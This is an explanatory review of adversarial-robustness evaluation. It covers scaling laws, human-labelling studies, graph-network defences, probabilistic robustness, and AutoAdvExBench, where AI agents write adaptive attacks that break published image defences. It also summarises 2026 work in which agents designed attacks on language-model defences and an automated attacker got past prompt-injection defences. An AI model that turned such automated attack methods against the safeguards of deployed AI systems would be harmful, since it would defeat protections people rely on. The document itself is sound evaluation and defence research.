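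The CIFAR-10 leader on RobustBench keeps 73.71% accuracy at 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who trained that model, wanted to know whether more computation could close the remaining gap. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas to the loss on attacked test images. With perfectly realistic training images, the main one is

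$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. If α were 0.5, for example, a network four times as large would halve the first term. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. With less realistic images, both B and E change.

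The fit implies that, with good synthetic images, the best use of a fixed amount of computation is to grow the network and the dataset at about the same rate. It also implies that the previous record holder was too large for the number of images it was trained on. With the same total computation, a network with 79 million weights trained on more images reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the earlier network, which had 267 million weights. Papers that compare training methods at equal computation should therefore check that the baseline's computation is divided sensibly between network size and data.

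The same formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10 to the power of 30 operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics cards. The prediction extrapolates to tens of millions of times the computation used in all the team's experiments. It also assumes WideResNets trained with TRADES, so a better method might follow a different curve.

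To find out why the curve might level off below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that their best model misclassified, either before or after AutoAttack altered them. Three members of the team classified the altered images and got about 64% right on average. If people would classify the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. GPT-4, given the same task, would score 85.31%.

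The team called an altered image valid if at least two of the four viewers (the three people and GPT-4) gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the attack had produced what looked like an object of a different class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

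These results weaken the assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters what a small image shows. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* makes the same observation in 2025 about attacks on CIFAR-100. But 90% is a rough estimate of the ceiling. Three team members are a small and unusual sample, and they also misclassified more than a tenth of the unaltered versions of these images, so the attack did not cause all their errors. The ceiling is also not a mathematical limit, since a classifier could in principle return the original label for an image that now looks like something else. The corrected score of 79.49% may also be too high, because AutoAttack keeps only one successful change per image. An image with an invalid change may have another that fools the model while leaving the object recognisable.

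The ceiling also depends on the attack. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people correctly classified more than 93% of images covered by geometric masks at every difficulty level, although these masks were among the most effective attacks on some models.

### Robust models and human categories

If attacks on robust models change what people see, those models may have learned to categorize images roughly as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ImageNet. The study took four robust models, with 42.2% to 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, and used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures to which two of the models gave different labels with high confidence. Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

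Each model agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to split it from another model. The average has to be 50%, because when two models give opposite answers to a two-way question, exactly one of them matches any given person. The narrow range shows that no model was consistently closer to people than the others. A fairer test used 17 other robust models that had played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Models with high robust accuracy at 4/255 can therefore still agree with people less often than people agree with each other on images outside that limit, at least on pictures designed to be difficult.

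### The choice of dataset and network

MNIST is useful because its networks can be small enough for their robustness to be computed exactly, as in the work of Tjeng and colleagues. But its images are unusually easy to defend. Most pixels are almost black or almost white, so an attack that can change each pixel by at most 0.3 can raise a black pixel only to 0.3 and lower a white one only to 0.7. A network that rounds each pixel to black or white undoes both changes. This doesn't work on colour photographs, where intermediate values carry much of the information. A defence that succeeds only on MNIST may depend on the images being nearly black and white.

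An image at the usual ImageNet resolution has 150,528 numbers, compared with 3,072 in CIFAR-10. Even with the l-infinity limit halved from 8/255 to 4/255, the largest permitted change has an l-2 length of 6.1 instead of 1.7. ImageNet also has a hundred times as many classes. Every attack step takes far more computation, which is why MultiRobustBench covers only CIFAR-10. Many ImageNet results come from only 1,000 test images. On such a sample, the two most robust models in the study by Reznik and colleagues differ by 2.2 points under AutoAttack, or 22 images.

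Rankings of training methods can change with the data and the network. For *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 229 models on seven datasets. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for three of their training methods.

| Dataset | Network | Plain adversarial training | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 46.34% | 48.99% | 46.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | 43.04% | 43.84% | 41.99% |
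| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 22.89% | 24.84% | 25.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-19 | 20.91% | 21.82% | 20.88% |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet-18 | 16.33% | 17.72% | 19.23% |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet-34 | 17.90% | 19.37% | 18.84% |

TRADES beats the plain method in all six rows, by 0.8 to 2.7 points, and this consistency is better evidence for it than a larger lead in one row would be. MART comes first in two rows and last in two others. A paper that tested MART only with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 would recommend it, even though the results with a VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 don't support that. The figures have no error bars, and the team mostly kept each method's settings the same across datasets, so some of the smaller differences may come from chance or poor tuning.

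### Seven defences for graph networks

Graph neural networks classify the nodes of a network, such as the papers in a citation database, from each node's features and its links to others. An attacker changes the classifications by adding or deleting up to a set number of links, either after training or, in a poisoning attack, before it.

In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2022), Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues surveyed 49 defences and found that almost none had been tested against an adaptive attack. The usual test took changes crafted against an undefended network and applied them to the defended one, as DEEPSEC had done with images. Mujkanovic and colleagues chose seven popular defences of different types before running any experiments, and tuned both the defences and the undefended baseline for robustness.

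They summarised each defence by the area under its curve of accuracy against the number of changed links. For attacks on the whole graph, they counted only the area above the accuracy of a simple network that ignores the links, because below that level the defender would do better to discard the graph. Adaptive attacks reduced the summary scores by 40% on average compared with replayed ones. Almost half the defences did worse than the undefended network, and most of the others did about as well as it.

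SVD-GCN failed most severely. It simplifies the table of links to its main patterns, because this tends to remove links added by one well-known attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues instead added links that fit the main patterns, mostly to nodes that already had many links. Changing 5% of the links after training reduced accuracy to 9%. SVD-GCN would have looked fairly robust if tested with the attacks that were strongest against the other six defences.

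Adaptive attacks are therefore needed for graphs as well as images. The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy seen with images did not appear with graphs, where the more accurate networks also tended to be more robust. Results also differed between the two citation graphs in the main experiments. One defence, GRAND, held up well on Citeseer but less well on Cora ML. Most researchers develop their defences on these same two graphs, so nobody knows how well the defences work on others.

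### Random changes instead of the worst one

An attacker looks for the worst permitted change, but a camera with a noisy sensor does not. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a random change within the limit leaves the model's answer correct:

$$\mathrm{PR}(x)=\Pr_{\delta}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big]$$

PRBench estimates this from 100 random changes per image and compares 13 training methods. Some train on random changes, and others use ordinary adversarial training. A hybrid method, AT-PR, uses PGD to look for regions where every change fools the model, and trains on those.

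The next table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compute the score for random changes only on images that the model classifies correctly before the change. The last two columns multiply that score by clean accuracy, so images the model already gets wrong count as failures.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Random changes, 8/255 | Same, over all images | Random changes of up to 0.12, over all images |
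|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0% | 97.64% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| Uniform random noise | 94.17% | 0% | 99.12% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| Worst few of 20 random changes (CVaR) | 89.91% | 0% | 98.67% | 88.7% | 61.4% |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 86.1% | 82.4% |
| Plain adversarial training | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 83.5% | 79.5% |

The undefended network resists 97.64% of random changes but no worst-case ones. In a linear model, the effects of changing each of the n inputs add up under the worst change but mostly cancel under random changes. If the weights are all the same size, randomly adding or subtracting the maximum allowed amount at each input typically moves the score only 1/√n as far as the worst change does, or about 1/55 as far for a CIFAR-10 image.

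Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and suggest that methods designed specifically to improve it may have little practical use. The third and fourth columns of figures lead to different conclusions. Among images the model classifies correctly, adversarial training beats noise training at 8/255. Over all images, it is about ten points behind because it gets many more clean images wrong. It leads on this measure only when the random changes are much larger. The PRBench team argue that resisting changes to a wrong answer is not meaningful robustness. That is a good reason to count those images as failures, but not to leave them out. Noise training is also about ten times faster per epoch.

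The network in the CVaR row kept 33.45% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, but 0% under a different attack loss and under AutoAttack. A paper that used only PGD could have presented this network as robust to both random and deliberate changes.

Supporters of probabilistic robustness argue that many applications only need errors to be rare. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls worst-case training overly conservative and proposes that models tolerate a small proportion of harmful changes in return for higher accuracy. This is reasonable when nobody is choosing the changes, but an attacker can look for the harmful ones. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) also notes that training on random changes leaves almost no worst-case robustness. A claim about security therefore needs a test with attacks, even if the probabilistic score is high.

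Even without an attacker, the score depends on the kind of noise the tester assumes. With a size setting of 0.12, the undefended network withstands 47.07% of uniform changes but only 30.6% of Gaussian ones. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a more cautious estimate for when the true distribution is unknown. Rare errors are also hard to measure with few samples. PRBench reports how many images withstand at least 99% of random changes, so an image tested with 100 samples can fail once and still pass. If 2% of changes cause errors on an image, twice the permitted rate, it would still pass about 40% of the time.

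## AutoAdvExBench: AI agents as the attackers

Outside experts attack few published defences. According to *AutoAdvExBench*, researchers don't usually consider breaking a single defence worth publishing, so papers on attacks tend to cover eight to thirteen at once. By 2025, later analyses had shown a little over thirty published defences to be ineffective, but a literature search for the benchmark found 1,652 papers that seemed to be about defences. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, partly blame poor evaluations for slow progress on even simple problems such as small changes to images.

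In 2021, Yao, Bielik and colleagues tried to automate the expert's work in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*. They treated adaptive attacks as combinations of reusable parts, which a program can search through. Such a program can only use the parts its designers thought of. An AI agent, here a language model that can read files and write and run code, could in principle study an unfamiliar defence and write whatever attack it needs. Carlini, Rando and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench, presented at ICML 2025, to measure how well agents do this. It also tests the 2020 claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

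### The defences and the task

The team started with 612,495 papers from the previous ten years. Automatic filters reduced these to 1,652 possible defence papers, and the team selected by hand 211 that clearly proposed a defence, had public code and differed from one another. They could get only 46 to run after a few hours' work on each, mostly because the code needed outdated software or lacked instructions. Some papers propose several defences or have more than one public implementation, so the 46 papers yielded 51 implementations.

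The benchmark also has 24 published defences that the creators of a Google self-study course rewrote to be short and easy to analyse. The rewritten versions resemble the "capture the flag" puzzles that security specialists use for practice. In the researchers' original code, by contrast, the relevant step may be surrounded by a thousand unrelated lines.

For each defence, the agent can have the source code, a way to run the defended classifier, the perturbation limit and 1,000 images. It must return altered versions of the images within the limit, which is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 on MNIST. The agent can also have the defence's paper, but in early trials this did not help and sometimes made the results worse. The evaluator runs the defence on the returned images, so the score doesn't depend on what the agent reports.

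A defence counts as broken if its accuracy under attack falls below half its clean accuracy. For example, if it classifies 90% of the original images correctly, the agent has to bring its accuracy below 45%.

### How many defences the agents broke

The table combines the figures in the final version of *AutoAdvExBench* with an earlier result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Attacker | Simplified defences broken (of 24) | Original implementations broken (of 51) |
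|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest set of agents | 87% | 37% |

Performance on the simplified defences was a poor guide to performance on the original code. Opus 4 broke only one more simplified defence than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more than twice as many original implementations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse than 3.5 on the simplified defences and better on the original code. Small differences in the last column are not very reliable, because the preprint gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet's count as six in one place and nine in another.

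These models are old by late 2026, so the figures are weak evidence of what agents can do now. The public log of the agents' attempts, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, covers no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody seems to have published benchmark results for a 2026 model.

Even the early agents sometimes did better than a fixed attack suite. One of them reduced a k-Winners-Take-All network's accuracy from 85.0% to 2.0%, whereas AutoAttack had left 18.50% accuracy on what was apparently a different network. But breaking a defence does not prove that the agent adapted its attack to it, because gradient-free attacks alone can break many defences, as Carlini's team note. When a defence's gradients pointed in a useless direction, Claude 3.7 Sonnet never found the right fix, and finding that fix is the part of the work that most needs an expert. In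 early 2025, the claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated was still roughly right for the harder cases.

### What an agent's failure shows

AutoAdvExBench divides the task into four stages, so we can see where the agent stopped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results on the 51 original implementations were as follows.

| Stage | Defences that reached the end of it | Failures at this stage |
|---|---|---|
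| Run the defence in a standard form | 31 | 20 |
| Make its gradient available | 22 | 9 |
| Carry out a one-step attack | 13 | 9 |
| Carry out an iterative attack that breaks the defence | 11 | 2 |

In 29 of the 40 failures, the agent failed before attacking the defence. Twenty of these failures came at the first stage, most often because the defence altered the image with complicated code that the agent could not convert. With some randomised defences, the agent had a correct version but didn't recognise that it was correct, because the outputs did not match exactly. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, an old software library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version does not have. A defence written in old code would therefore look more robust under this test, even though the old code does not make it more secure.

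Carlini broke the second version of the SABRE defence by changing one line, yet the best agent only reduced that version's accuracy from 99.4% to 99.2%. The third version's accuracy fell from 87.9% to 18.6%. A reader who knew only the agents' results might conclude that the second version was far more robust than the third.

In other cases the agent failed because the defence is fairly robust. The best agent reduced the accuracy of the benchmark's TRADES defence from 85.4% to 57.2%. That is only a few points above what other TRADES networks keep under strong attacks, but it counts as a failure because the threshold is 42.7%. Even a perfect attack might not get below that. An attack can also seriously damage a weaker defence and still count as a failure. Lee and Kim's attack cut DiffPure to 46.84%, about 24 points below the original claim, but that result would narrowly miss the 45.6% threshold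 for the benchmark's copy. The 37% therefore reflects both the agents' limitations and the strength of the defences, and the highest possible score is probably well below 100%.

Each defence's accuracy under attack is more informative than the number of defences broken, and Carlini's team recommend plotting all of these accuracies in order. If a summary is necessary, they suggest giving the average accuracy as well as the number of breaks. Returning every image unchanged would leave an average accuracy of 85.8%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attacks reduced it to 63.5%.

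The team warn that a successful attack in the benchmark does not prove the defence method is broken, because they may have used poor settings or a simplified version. Their copy of DISCO, for example, had an accuracy of 8.9% before any attack, so it was probably set up incorrectly. If the altered images stay within the limit, a successful attack does prove that the model the agent attacked is broken, but someone still has to check that this model matches the one in the defence's original paper.

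### Evidence from 2026

Newer agents seem much better at carrying out a test from start to finish. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) gave agents a small medical prediction model, patient data and written instructions for four tests, including a version of FGSM. The agents had to write all the code themselves within 40 turns and combine the results into a score. Each agent attempted six versions of the task, three times each.

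| Agent | Runs completed correctly (of 18) | Total cost | Cost per correct run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18 | $8 | $0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | $12 | $0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | $27 | $2.45 |

GPT-4o failed because it stopped before writing the report, submitted an empty file or made an arithmetic mistake in the final score. These errors had little to do with adversarial examples, and the newer models avoided them. But the task was much easier than AutoAdvExBench in one respect, because the agents followed a fixed specification and did not have to work out why an attack was failing. Even a perfectly executed audit can miss most of a model's weaknesses if it relies on a one-step attack.

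Work on language models provides better evidence of adaptation. In 2025, researchers adapted their attacks to 12 language-model defences, and most of the defences failed despite the good results originally reported for them. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) then had agents design the attacks. The agents started with a library of more than 30 existing attack methods, then repeatedly wrote new ones and scored them with a fixed amount of computation. Their best methods beat the existing ones against two defended language models, even though in one case the agents had developed them on unrelated models. This makes the 2020 claim look doubtful today, but it does not provide a new figure for image defences, where the agent may also have to deal with old code and misleading gradients.

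Panfilov and colleagues argue that such an automated attack should be the minimum standard for testing a defence. That seems reasonable, since authors can use an agent instead of finding an expert willing to attack their work.

### Reporting the agent's budget

AutoAdvExBench sets no limit on attempts, running time or cost, but asks people to report all three. In the team's own tests, the agents cost from $0.51 per defence with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $3.74 with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. Attempting all 75 defences therefore cost about $38 to $280 in model fees, which is very little compared with the cost of an expert's time. The agents ran for 24 to 56 hours on a single graphics card, apparently for the whole set.

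However, cost is a poor measure of an agent's effort. The o1 agent cost seven times as much as the Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent but broke only three of the original implementations in the stage-by-stage results, while the Sonnet agent broke six. In Eniolade's test, GPT-4o was the most expensive agent and the least successful. Token counts are also a poor measure, because companies divide text into tokens differently. A paper should therefore name the exact model and describe its tools and instructions, as well as give the cost. Without tools designed for the task, three models together broke only three defences, even after 30 rounds of correcting their code for each defence.

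The number of attempts can greatly change the result. *Adaptive Adversaries* tested language models in 21 scenarios against an attacker that could see earlier replies and change its approach. Attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time when only the first round counted, and 8.3–19.0% when the attacker had 15 rounds. Three attacker models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. Using several attackers also helped against image defences, though to a smaller extent. In the preprint of *AutoAdvExBench*, agents broke 14 original implementations, including three that only Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its extended reasoning mode broke, although reasoning models generally did worse.

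An agent's results also vary from run to run. Suppose an agent breaks a certain defence in 30% of its attempts. Five independent attempts will still all fail about 17% of the time. If an evaluator makes one attempt on each of two equally weak defences, there is a 42% chance that exactly one will break. Reporting every attempt, including the failed ones, would prevent readers from mistaking this chance result for a difference between the defences.

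### Giving every defence the same agent

The DEEPSEC team complained that the strength of an adaptive attack depends on who designs it. Using an agent partly addresses this, because an evaluator can attack every defence, including the baseline, with the same model, tools and budget, and others can repeat the test as long as the model remains available. Unlike a fixed suite, the agent can still design a different attack for each defence.

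Work on prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that an AI agent reads, suggests that this design can separate good defences from bad ones. *AutoDojo* (2026) ran an automated adaptive attacker against several defences, including five that had stopped nearly all of a fixed set of attacks. The attacker got past four of those five, but the fifth, Progent, held up.

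Equal budgets do not guarantee equal tests, though. Consider two invented defences attacked by the same agent.

| Agent's running time | Accuracy of defence A | Accuracy of defence B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 62% | 75% |
| 10 hours | 55% | 48% |
| 50 hours | 54% | 20% |

After an hour, B looks better by 13 points. After 50 hours, A is ahead by 34, and B's accuracy may still be falling. B might look better at first only because its code is messier, or because it takes longer to run and the agent gets through fewer experiments in an hour. Evaluators can reduce the problem of messy code by converting every defence to the same modern software and checking that it runs before the agent starts. This would have removed the cause of many of the failures in AutoAdvExBench. For slow defences, it helps to set separate limits on the agent's own work and the computation used by its attacks, and to publish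 the whole accuracy curve.

Some of the defences in AutoAdvExBench have published breaks, which a model could have seen in training. This seemed to matter little in 2025, when giving agents the paper that had broken a defence did not improve their results much. It may matter more in future, because a more capable model might repeat the published attack, and the agents' logs, which are now public, could also end up in training data. New defences would then tend to look more robust than old ones, because an agent would have to devise its own attacks on them. Carlini's team suggest updating the benchmark with new defences as they appear.

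An evaluator can also check the agent itself by adding a few defences with known weaknesses, written in the same style as the rest and modified so that the agent cannot look up the answer. If the agent fails to find these weaknesses within its budget, its failure to break a new defence is very weak evidence that the defence is robust. The set should also include an adversarially trained network that experts have already attacked thoroughly. If the agent's attack leaves that network with 70% accuracy when the best known attack leaves 50%, the agent's accuracy figures for the other defences are probably too high as well, by amounts that may differ between defences.
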